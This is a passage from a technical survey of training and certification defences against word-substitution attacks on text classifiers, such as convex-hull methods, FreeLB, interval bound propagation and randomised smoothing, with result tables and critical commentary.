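| Dataset and model | Ordinary (%) | Random synonyms (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Box (%) | DNE (%) |
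|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.4 | 9.2 | 77.2 | 66.9 | 77.2 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 2.0 | 13.3 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 76.5 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 0.0 | 8.1 | 32.0 | 64.3 | 77.2 |
| AG News, recurrent | 9.8 | 51.9 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 89.5 |
| SNLI, BERT | 19.9 | 27.0 | 58.2 | not tested | 61.6 |

DNE had its largest advantage on the recurrent network, and it lost little clean accuracy there, scoring 88.2% on IMDB, compared with 89.8% after ordinary training and 76.8% with boxes. On the bag-of-words model, it only tied with adversarial training on real words. On SNLI with BERT, it beat adversarial training by only 3.4 points.

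Zhou and colleagues also removed one component at a time on IMDB.

| Component removed | Accuracy under the genetic attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Expansion of the hull | 30.4 |
| Gradient search | 40.8 |
| Joint updates of a word and its substitutes | 62.6 |
| Averaging at test time | 66.0 |

Random points from the expanded hull, with no search, gave only 40.8%, so sampling from a region has the same weakness as sampling sentences. The 45-point loss without expansion is harder to interpret because the unexpanded hull already contains every text the attacker can produce. The loss may come mainly from the mismatch with test-time averaging. Removing the expansion and the averaging together would have tested this.

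The size of the expansion also involves a trade-off between accuracy under attack and clean accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raising the relative weight of the second-hop words from 0.02 to 0.5 increased accuracy under the genetic attack from 68.2% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. At the higher weight, raising $\alpha$ to 1 added another 1.8 points under attack but reduced clean accuracy to 81.6%.

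### Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination

Dong and colleagues set three criteria for a good region. It must contain every allowed substitution (inclusiveness). It must otherwise be as small as possible, to avoid wasting training on impossible inputs (exclusiveness). It must also be continuous and convex, so that a gradient search can move through it (ease of optimisation). The convex hull meets all three criteria, whereas a small ball can fail the first, a box fails the second, and a plain list of words fails the third.

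They call the hull the theoretical optimum, which is correct only if the region must be convex. A convex region also does not make the search easy, because the loss inside it can have many peaks.

Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), also searches over softmax weights, but it favours points close to real words. For the weights $w_{ij}$ at position $i$, it calculates the entropy

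$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}.$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight. With three words, it is 0.64 for weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when the weights are equal. The search maximises the loss minus a penalty on the average entropy over the text's $L$ words:

$$\max_w \; \ell(w) - \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i).$$

A linear loss would always be highest at a corner of the hull, which is a real word. A neural network's loss is nonlinear, so the search may instead end at a point such as an even blend of three words, which no attacker could type. The penalty favours points where one word dominates, a property called sparsity. ASCC then trains the network to label the original text correctly and to give nearly the same output at the point the search found.

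For a convolutional network on IMDB, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 improved accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and under the genetic attack from 75.1% to 78.2%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 80.6% to 82.2%. At $\gamma = 15$, accuracy under the genetic attack fell to 76.1%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a search too restricted to find strong attacks. They also suggest that DNE's weights can start sparse but become less so during its search, because it has no sparsity penalty.

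The next table gives accuracy under the genetic attack and PWWS on 1,000 IMDB reviews and the full SNLI test set of 9,824 pairs. "Gradient-chosen words" means training on real substitutes that the gradient marks as damaging.

| Dataset and model | Attack | Ordinary (%) | Ball (%) | Gradient-chosen words (%) | Box (%) | ASCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, recurrent | Genetic | 1.0 | 20.1 | 72.5 | 64.7 | 79.0 |
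| IMDB, recurrent | PWWS | 0.2 | 11.7 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 77.1 |
| IMDB, convolutional | Genetic | 7.0 | 36.7 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| IMDB, convolutional | PWWS | 11.3 | 46.2 | 74.1 | 69.5 | 76.2 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Genetic | 28.8 | 35.0 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| SNLI, bag of words | PWWS | 15.4 | 16.7 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 75.1 |

The hull method did best in every row. But the methods differ in more than the shape of the region, because the box method minimises a proven bound over the whole box, while the ball and hull methods train on single points found by a search. Training on real words, with no region, also came within about two points of ASCC in one row.

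ASCC lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5% for the recurrent network on IMDB. With BERT, clean accuracy fell further, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Ivgi and Berant's online search, which trains on real sentences, slightly raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB. One possible reason is that ASCC's hull lets every word in a review move at once, while Ivgi and Berant's attack space allows changes to only 10% of the words.

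Much of the robustness ends up in the word embeddings. Dong and colleagues took the embeddings from an ASCC-trained model, froze them, and trained a new recurrent network on IMDB in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, versus 7.9% for a network with GloVe embeddings. ASCC probably moves a word and its substitutes closer together. This change applies in every text that contains those words, so training can protect far more texts than it uses.

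Moving synonyms too close together can reduce accuracy on clean text. Dong and colleagues describe a defence that treats each group of linked synonyms as one word. Substitutions within a group then cannot change the output, so accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both with and without an attack.

### FreeLB and the size of the ball

A ball has one practical advantage over a hull, which is that the developer needs no list of synonyms. FreeLB, the best-known method of this kind, adds a perturbation $\delta$ (a small change) to the embeddings $X$ of a whole text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from a random $\delta$ and take $K$ steps of size $s$ in the direction $g$ that raises the loss:

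$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves $\delta$ back to the surface of the ball whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$. Each backward pass also yields a gradient for the network's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over the $K$ steps and then updates the parameters once, so the network in effect trains on $K$ altered versions of every text.

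Zhu, Cheng and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They describe their perturbations as strictly stronger than attacks on real text, because embeddings can move in ways that words cannot. That would hold only if the ball were large enough to contain the attacks. The length of $\delta$ combines the movements of all words, so if one substitution moves a word by a distance $d$, 25 such substitutions move the text by $5d$. A ball just large enough to contain single substitutions therefore excludes most combinations of them.

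Li and colleagues tested how this limit on perturbation size, $\varepsilon$, affects BERT on AG News. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical setting, the FreeLB-trained model's accuracy under TextFooler attack was 30.5%. It rose to 36.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 45.8% at $\varepsilon = 1$, the same as with no limit. They named the version without a limit FreeLB++ and gave it more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Even without the limit, the perturbation can grow by at most $ts$ in $t$ steps of size $s$. Too many steps reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

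### Results when the defender lacks the attacker's synonyms

Li and colleagues included these methods in the benchmark they used to test AMDA on BERT. They did not give DNE and ASCC the attacker's synonym list.

| Training | AG News, clean (%) | AG News, TextFooler (%) | AG News, BERT-Attack (%) | IMDB, clean (%) | IMDB, TextFooler (%) | IMDB, BERT-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
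| ADA | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best overall and slightly improved clean accuracy, although it was no better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News. The hull methods, DNE and ASCC, did much worse than in their original papers. When given the attacker's synonyms, DNE's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9%, and ASCC's rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. A precisely fitted region is therefore a disadvantage if the attacker uses words outside it.

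The benchmark may understate the robustness of the hull methods. The attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted embeddings, while the defenders used plain GloVe vectors, which can place antonyms close together. A hull built from these neighbours could train the classifier to treat opposites as interchangeable. But real attackers do not reveal their synonym lists, so the results in the original papers are too optimistic for most uses.

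These figures are also relevant to a dispute over whether training on small perturbations of embeddings helps against word substitutions at all. *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) cites Si and colleagues for the view that such training is ineffective compared with ADA. The evidence since then does not support such a general claim. Ivgi and Berant found that FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 21 points on IMDB but only 1.6 on SST-2, and RoBERTa's by 5.8 on BoolQ. In the benchmark, ordinary FreeLB beat ADA on IMDB against both attacks in the table, but lost to it on AG News under TextFooler.

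Zhu, Gu and colleagues found a smaller effect on IMDB, where FreeLB and ADA each raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.7% to 34.6%. FreeLB++ with 30 steps reached 49.8%. Removing the limit on perturbation size mattered less on SST-2, where FreeLB scored 42.7%, FreeLB++ 45.6% and ADA 46.7%. Small perturbations give some protection, but how much varies widely between datasets and tests. Larger perturbations help most on long reviews.

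### Starting near the decision boundary

Zhu, Gu and colleagues wanted the benefit of a large region with a shorter search. Their geometry-aware training first runs a word-substitution attack on each training text, then undoes the last substitution so that the classifier labels the text correctly again. The result, which they call a "friendly" adversarial example, lies close to the decision boundary, so a gradient search from there needs few steps. The developer generates these texts once and trains on them alongside the originals, applying perturbations to both.

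The idea came from a test in which the researchers trained BERT only on altered SST-2 texts. The model labelled about 15% of clean test sentences correctly after training on ordinary adversarial examples, and about 93% after training on friendly ones. The researchers conclude that texts beyond the boundary are extremely harmful to accuracy. But guessing would score about 50% on a two-class task, so a model at 15% has mostly learned to give the opposite label. The original classifier had mislabelled every text in that training set, so a new model could fit them all by reversing the original classifier's decisions. ADA avoids this by keeping the clean texts, and in the same paper it lowered clean accuracy only from 92.4% to 92.2%.

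With one gradient step per text, the method gave BERT 58.3% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 50.2% for FreeLB++ with 50 steps. On SST-2 the two were about equal, at 45.8% and 45.5%. Combining friendly examples with 30 steps of FreeLB++ gave 59.0% on IMDB and 52.5% on SST-2. Even without a gradient search, friendly examples raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextBugger from 38.5% to 44.4%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary adversarial examples.

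### Subword tokens and missed worst points

Convex hulls are harder to define for models like BERT, which split rarer words into several tokens. If "good" is one token and a substitute is two, there is no obvious way to average one vector with two. Ivgi and Berant list this problem among the main weaknesses of gradient-based methods. A developer could drop such substitutes, add an empty token to the shorter word, or average the longer word's token vectors. The first option leaves gaps in the region, and the other two create inputs that BERT never receives from real text. FreeLB avoids the problem because it perturbs the embeddings of the tokens already present, so it doesn't need a substitute's embedding, but it cannot represent a change in the number of tokens.

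All these methods also depend on a search that may miss the worst point. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues note that the loss is not a concave function of the perturbation, so it can have several peaks. A gradient search climbs from its starting point and may stop at a low peak even when a real substitution elsewhere would raise the loss more. Random starting points and extra steps make this less likely but cannot rule it out. A model can therefore have a low loss at every point the search found and still have adversarial examples inside the hull.

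### Word frequencies instead of gradients

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, replaced the gradient search with a simple rule based on how common the words are. They had noticed that successful attacks tend to produce $n$-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) that occur less frequently in the training data. Across six attacks, three kinds of model and two datasets, 93.5% of adversarial examples had a lower average 2-gram frequency than the original text.

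Word-pair frequencies can be used to detect a substitution that single-word frequencies would not show. In one example, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in the phrase "will be impressed by". "Stunning" was the more common word, with 22 occurrences to 6 for "impressed", but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred in the training data.

The 93.5% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for random substitutions, because the words people choose are often more common than their synonyms. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence in a second test, where they made random substitutions in IMDB texts, some lowering the n-gram frequency and others raising it. Classifiers did worse on the texts with lower frequencies.

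Their training method keeps DNE's weighted averages but shifts weight towards the substitutes that form the rarest word pairs with their neighbours. It updates the frequency counts during training, so a heavily weighted substitute becomes less rare and the weight shifts to others. The table gives averages over convolutional, recurrent and BERT models and three attacks: PWWS, TextFooler and a local search. The defences used the same substitution sets as the attacks.

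| Training | IMDB, under attack (%) | AG News, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7 | 59.1 |
| Hull, gradient search | 68.2 | 86.1 |
| Hull, single-word frequency | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| Hull, two-word frequency | 69.3 | 85.5 |

The two-word rule came within about a point of the gradient search on both datasets. The convolutional network also had higher clean accuracy on IMDB after training with the rule (87.6%) than after gradient training (83.8%). The rule does not check which substitutions damage the classifier's prediction, so training inside the hull can apparently work well without finding the worst point. Alternatively, the gradient search may not have been finding the worst points either.

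## Guarantees that cover every allowed substitution

Certified training replaces the gradient search with a calculated upper bound on the loss across the whole region. The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for each value inside the network. If the correct label still scores highest under the worst combination of values in these ranges, no allowed substitution can change the prediction.

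### A box around each word

IBP starts with the smallest axis-aligned box around each substitution set. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the box at position $i$ runs from $\ell_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$ on that coordinate:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

The next step is to work out the range of each number in the first layer from these boxes, then the range of each number in the second layer from the first, and so on. For a linear step $z = a \cdot v + b$, the lowest and highest values are $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

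$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\cdot(\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a|\cdot(u - \ell).$$

An activation function that never decreases maps the endpoints of an input range to the endpoints of the output range. Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for the softmax function, which recurrent and attention networks need.

An example is the two-word review "good film". As before, "good" is at $(0,0)$, and its substitutes "fine" and "great" are at $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. "Film" is at $(1,0)$, and its only substitute, "movie", is at $(1,1)$. A linear classifier subtracts each word's first coordinate from its second, sums the results and adds 2.5. A score above zero means "positive".

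| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| good film | 1.5 |
| fine film | 0.5 |
| great film | 2.5 |
| good movie | 2.5 |
| fine movie | 1.5 |
| great movie | 3.5 |

The classifier is robust, since all six scores are positive. IBP computes bounds on the score from a box for each word instead of checking the six texts. The first word's box runs from 0 to 2 on both coordinates, and the second word's box is fixed at 1 on the first coordinate and runs from 0 to 1 on the second. The formulas give $\mu = 2$ and $r = 2.5$, so the score must lie between −0.5 and 4.5. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP fails to prove that the classifier is robust.

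The cause is the corner $(2,0)$ of the first box, which would contribute −2 to the score even though no allowed word is there. The box fits much better if the subtraction is done before the box is computed. "Good", "fine" and "great" then become the single numbers 0, −1 and 1, with a range from −1 to 1. The lower bound on the total is now $-1 - 1 + 2.5 = 0.5$, which is the true minimum, and the proof succeeds.

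Jia and colleagues applied the same idea by putting a trainable layer between the GloVe embeddings and the boxes, so that training could rearrange the word vectors to fit into tighter boxes. Without this layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews.

### Training on the worst-case bound

The last range that IBP calculates is the range of the loss. Its upper end, $u^{final}$, is at least as large as the loss on any text in the attack space. Certified training minimises a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss $\ell$:

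$$\min_\theta \sum_i (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \kappa\,u^{final}(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Jia and colleagues began training with boxes shrunk to a point and gradually expanded them to full size. Training with full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five points.

On IMDB, the convolutional network had the highest certified accuracy at 74.2%, followed by the bag-of-words model at 68.9% and the recurrent network at 63.0%. On SNLI, both models exceeded 72%. An epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, a far smaller slowdown than that of online augmentation with a good search. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

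The main drawback was in clean accuracy, which fell by eight points for the convolutional network on IMDB. The network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, so it was underfitting rather than failing to generalise. Making it deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

### A limit on the number of changes

Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word at once. Huang and colleagues allow at most $\delta$ changes, a limit that a set of boxes cannot represent. They instead use the region described earlier, which stretches each one-word change to $\delta$ times its length, and call it a simplex. They pass every corner of the simplex through the first layer, take the lowest and highest results as the first ranges, and use ordinary IBP from there.

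The difference matters most for long texts. Suppose a review has 97 replaceable words, and replacing each one can lower a linear classifier's score by up to 0.1. Boxes allow for a total fall of 9.7, while the simplex for three changes allows for 0.3.

Stretching can also make the simplex too large. In the "good film" example, the worst single change is replacing "good" with "fine", which lowers the score by 1. With two changes allowed, the simplex doubles this drop to 2 and gives a lowest score of −0.5. The attacker cannot reach that score, because "good" can change only once and replacing "film" raises the score.

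The next table adds random augmentation and certified training to Huang and colleagues' exact robust accuracy results. Random augmentation here means adding one randomly altered version of each original text at every training step.

| Permitted changes | Ordinary (%) | Random augmentation (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Certified training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms, film-review sentences | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
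| Up to 2 typos, AG News | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |
| Up to 3 typos, film-review sentences | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |

This is some of the best evidence for the coverage argument. Certified training beat adversarial training by only two points against synonyms, where the attack spaces were small, but by 47 points against three typos, where a sentence could have over a million versions. Part of the difference may come from the kind of change, since typos and synonyms alter the input of a character-based network differently. Certified training lowered clean accuracy by two to six points.

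### Why merging synonyms fails

A simpler way to guarantee that a substitution has no effect is to give a word and all its substitutes the same embedding, as in the defence Dong and colleagues describe. This would require no bounds or special training.

A shared embedding carries over from one pair of words to the next, even when similarity does not. If "good" and "fine" share an embedding, and "fine" and "acceptable" do too, then "good" and "acceptable" must also share it. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, the chains of substitutes described earlier would give 19,122 words the same embedding, including "good" and "bad". A sentiment classifier could hardly work without telling those two words apart.

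Merging would do little for the rest of the vocabulary, since most of those words have no substitutes and need no protection. Only about 6,500 words, or 13% of the vocabulary, are in groups small enough to merge without losing much. IBP avoids the problem because each word keeps its own box. The box for "fine" can overlap with the boxes for both "good" and "acceptable" without forcing "good" and "acceptable" together.

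### Why the bounds fail for deep transformers

IBP treats every number in a layer as if it could vary independently of the others. Suppose two numbers in one layer both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. IBP uses only their separate ranges, so it bounds the result between −2 and 2.

Such errors compound from layer to layer. If each of BERT's 12 layers doubled the width of the ranges, the final range would be 4,096 times too wide. Attention makes this worse because it multiplies uncertain numbers together and combines information from every position in the text. Jia and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their recurrent network, which performs a long chain of calculations because it processes a review one word at a time.

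In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried IBP on BERT and got no usable bound. Huang and colleagues had tested only networks with a few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. IBP can therefore give strong guarantees for small networks, but no usable ones for the most accurate classifiers.

### Randomised smoothing with substitutions

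Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many random versions of each input, runs the classifier $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted the method to word substitutions.

SAFER gives each word $w$ a list $P_w$ of up to $K$ similar words and draws replacements from it at random. These lists differ from the attacker's substitution sets and are usually larger. Let $g(x,c)$ be the probability that $f$ gives label $c$ to a random version of the text $x$. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest $g(x,c)$.

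The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", SAFER draws from the list for "fine" instead. Suppose each list has ten words. The list for "good" shares at least nine of them with the list of any allowed substitute, and the lists for "film" and "movie" share eight. After both words change, SAFER could equally have drawn at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of the random versions from the original text. The other 28% may be new, but even if $f$ mislabels all of them, the correct label's share of the vote falls by at most 28 points. If 85% of the random versions of "good film" get the label "positive", at least 57% still do after any allowed attack, so "positive" still wins the vote.

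In general, let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list for the word at position $i$ and the list for any of its allowed substitutes. If the attacker can change every word, no vote share can move by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_i.$$

The guarantee holds if the correct label $y$ leads the runner-up $y_B$ by enough to survive a loss of $q_X$ on one side and a gain of $q_X$ on the other:

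$$g(x,y) - g(x,y_B) - 2q_X > 0.$$

With two labels, the correct one's share of the vote must exceed 50% plus $q_X$. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone. A bound that also used the network's structure might certify more texts.

The condition is strict for long reviews. If an attacker can change all 97 replaceable words in an average IMDB review, the product of the overlaps must exceed 0.5, so the typical overlap must be above 99.3%. SAFER can achieve this because of how it builds the lists. It links each word to its synonyms, then to their synonyms, and takes the $K$ nearest words in the resulting group. If the group has no more than $K$ words, all its members have the same list, so swapping one for another changes nothing, as if the synonyms had been merged. Larger groups are split into overlapping lists.

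The choice of $K$ shows the cost of this on IMDB, with a convolutional network.

| Words per list, $K$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Short lists overlap too little for the proof to work. Long lists overlap well but include unrelated words, and at $K = 1{,}000$ the classifier loses a fifth of its clean accuracy.

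With the same kind of network, SAFER's certified accuracy of 81.16% on IMDB was only slightly better than the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues measured for Jia and colleagues' method. That difference could be chance, since the test set had 1,250 reviews. The gain was clearer on Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, where SAFER reached 24.92% and the earlier method reached 14.00%. SAFER's larger advantage is that it also works with BERT, which reached 87.35% on IMDB.

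### Why sampling can support a guarantee here

SAFER trains $f$ on randomly altered texts, much like the random augmentation that gave Jia and colleagues' networks no useful certificate. Both methods sample only a tiny fraction of the possible altered texts. SAFER's guarantee comes from the vote at test time, and it holds for any $f$, regardless of how it was trained.

Training on samples cannot guarantee that an ordinary classifier is right on every text, because the samples can miss a rare adversarial one.

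The smoothed classifier's output depends instead on an average over random versions of its input. If the attacker submits the same adversarial text, $f$ probably labels most of the new random versions correctly. Rare errors barely affect the average, so missing them in the estimate does no harm. Random samples estimate the average accurately however large the space is, but they cover only the original text. The overlap calculation is needed to extend the result to every text the attacker can produce.

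The guarantee does not make $f$ itself robust. It is also statistical, because Ye and colleagues estimate the vote from 5,000 sampled versions of the text and accept a 1% chance of certifying a text that does not meet the condition. For two labels, Hoeffding's inequality then adds about 2.3 percentage points to the required vote share. In the "good film" example, $f$ would have to label 80.3% of the sampled versions positive instead of 78%.

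It is also slow. If one run of $f$ takes 10 milliseconds, 5,000 runs in sequence take 50 seconds, although a graphics processor can run many at once. Everyday predictions can use fewer draws, but the proof applies to the ideal average, and a vote over few draws may occasionally return a different label.

### Masking words instead of replacing them

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, hides words instead of replacing them. It makes many copies of a text, masks a random share of the words in each, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same idea to search ranking, explains that an attacker usually changes only a few words, so most masked copies will hide at least one of the changed words.

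If masking hides every changed word, the masked copy is identical to one made from the original text. With a masking rate of $m$, this happens in about $m^d$ of the copies when the attacker changes $d$ words. At a rate of 90%, about 59% of the copies hide all five words of a five-word change, so the correct label can keep its majority even if the classifier mislabels every other copy. The argument holds for any replacement words, so RanMASK needs no synonym list, only a limit on how many words the attacker may change.

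The following figures for AG News come from *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related method. The last column gives the largest number of changes at which more than half the texts are still classified correctly.

| Words masked (%) | Accuracy (%) | Certified changes, median |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 |
| 60 | 95.7 | 2 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 |

The last two rows fit the argument above, since $0.8^3$ is 0.51 and $0.9^5$ is 0.59, but the first two do not. At a masking rate of 40%, a single changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies, which is enough to outvote the rest. The certificates also depend on a quantity that *MaskPure* approximates by the correct label's vote share, so those at low masking rates may be weaker than a strict proof.

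At a masking rate of 90%, a 43-word news item has only about four visible words. Accuracy is still a surprising 91.1%, probably because of topic words such as team or company names. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK resists attacks but loses more clean accuracy than other defences, and that its masking rate needs careful tuning.

### Combining the two methods

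Zhao and colleagues' method, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), combines IBP with smoothing. IBP works well in shallow networks and smoothing works with deep ones, so CISS uses each at the depth it suits.

1. A shallow convolutional network turns the text into a vector. IBP calculates $\hat{R}$, the furthest that any allowed combination of substitutions can move this vector.
2. CISS adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the vector and passes the result to BERT through another small network. It repeats this many times and takes a vote.
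3. If the winning label has a true vote share of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no shift shorter than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.
4. The text is certified if $\hat{R}$ is no larger than $R$.

With $\sigma = 1$ and a vote share of 98%, $R$ is about 2.05. Training adds a penalty whenever $\hat{R}$ comes too close to $R$, so the first network learns to keep substitutes close together.

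CISS uses about 30,000 noisy samples per text to reach 99.9% confidence. Even if all of them receive the same label, this shows only that $p$ is at least 0.99977, so CISS cannot certify shifts larger than about 3.5.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods with Jia and colleagues' substitution table and no limit on the number of changes.

| Method | Network | IMDB, certified (%) | Yelp, certified (%) |
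|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Convolutional | 68.60 | 83.81 |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 |
| CISS | Convolutional, then BERT | 76.45 | 90.58 |

CISS also had 78.29% accuracy on IMDB under an attack that searches the convex hull and converts the result into real words. Its robust accuracy on those reviews is therefore probably between 76.45% and 78.29%, which is a narrow range for a model that contains BERT.

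Certified accuracies are comparable only when the substitution table is the same. IBP's 68.60% is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably because they filtered the attacker's substitutes with a language model and Zhao and colleagues did not. SAFER dropped further, losing 18 points with the new table from the 87.35% it had reached with its own, which accepts only very similar words. The confidence level also rose from 99% to 99.9%, but that is unlikely to account for most of the loss.

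Zhao and colleagues present CISS as a way to remove misleading correlations, such as one between jargon and negative reviews. The proof uses only the bound on $\hat{R}$ and the vote, so it does not depend on this interpretation.

### Bounds on slope and curvature

A recent method takes another route. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how steeply a network's output can change and how quickly the slope itself can change. Let $M_j$ be the largest possible slope of an output $F$ in input coordinate $j$, and let $T_{jk}$ be the largest possible second derivative in coordinates $j$ and $k$. If a substitution moves the input by $\delta$, then

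$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Training adds the sums of all $M_j$ and $T_{jk}$ to the loss, which encourages a smoother network. Bouri and colleagues derive the bounds for a convolutional and a recurrent network, both with GloVe embeddings. Substitutions must leave the length of the text unchanged.

The second term does not make the guarantee stronger. If the slope never exceeds 2, the second derivative never exceeds 1, and a word moves by 0.5, the slope alone limits the change in output to 1, while the full formula gives a looser limit of 1.125. If S-GBT does better than an earlier method that limits only the slope, the reason must be the second term's effect on training.

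The paper's abstract claims an improvement of up to 23.4% in certified robust accuracy, but its results table gives only accuracy under three attacks, with no certified figures. The table also counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which favours a model with low clean accuracy. The last column below multiplies clean accuracy by accuracy under PWWS to estimate the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly under that attack.

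| Network and dataset | Training limits | Clean accuracy (%) | Survive PWWS, of correct texts (%) | Survive PWWS, of all texts (%, arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | Slope | 90.2 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| Convolutional, IMDB | Slope and curvature | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.8 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | Slope | 89.6 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | Slope and curvature | 88.4 | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | Slope | 72.8 | 66.2 | 48.2 |
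| Convolutional, Yahoo | Slope and curvature | 63.3 | 88.6 | 56.1 |

By this measure, limiting the curvature made the convolutional network worse on IMDB, because the network lost almost 11 points of clean accuracy. It helped in the other two cases, though by less than the published comparison suggests. These results are useful evidence about resistance to particular attacks, but they do not show what share of texts S-GBT can certify.

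### Joining search with bounds

In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) let a developer specify the allowed edits as rules, which can include insertions, deletions and swaps as well as substitutions. Their training method splits the rules into two groups because some edits are better suited to search and others to bounds. It searches for damaging edits from one group, and for each candidate it uses interval bounds to cover all the edits from the other.

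Suppose an attacker may delete one word and replace any of the others with synonyms. Deletion shifts all the later words, so a box around each position would also have to contain the unrelated word that follows it. But a 20-word sentence has only 20 possible deletions, so a search can try several and put synonym boxes around the words in each shortened sentence. This covers far more combinations than search alone, with tighter ranges than bounds alone. If the search skips some deletions, however, the training loss no longer bounds the worst case, and a guarantee requires a separate check after training.

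The three researchers followed this in 2021 with ARC, a certification method for recurrent networks that also starts from developer-written rules and uses interval bounds. Bouri and colleagues note that ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions grows.

### Changes outside the declared rules

Each of these guarantees covers only the edits that the developer declared in advance. If the substitution table lists eight neighbours of "good", the proof does not cover an attack that uses a ninth. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" token to every synonym set as a first step against unlisted words, but they did not test this. RanMASK covers unlisted words, but only up to a limit on the number of words changed.

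Most of the proofs don't cover insertions, deletions or paraphrases either, because each box or list applies to a fixed word position. A certified model may still handle these edits well. When Zhao and colleagues combined substitutions with random insertions and deletions on IMDB, CISS scored 74.3%, about two points below its certified accuracy. This result applies only to the edits they tested, and a different attack might lower accuracy further.

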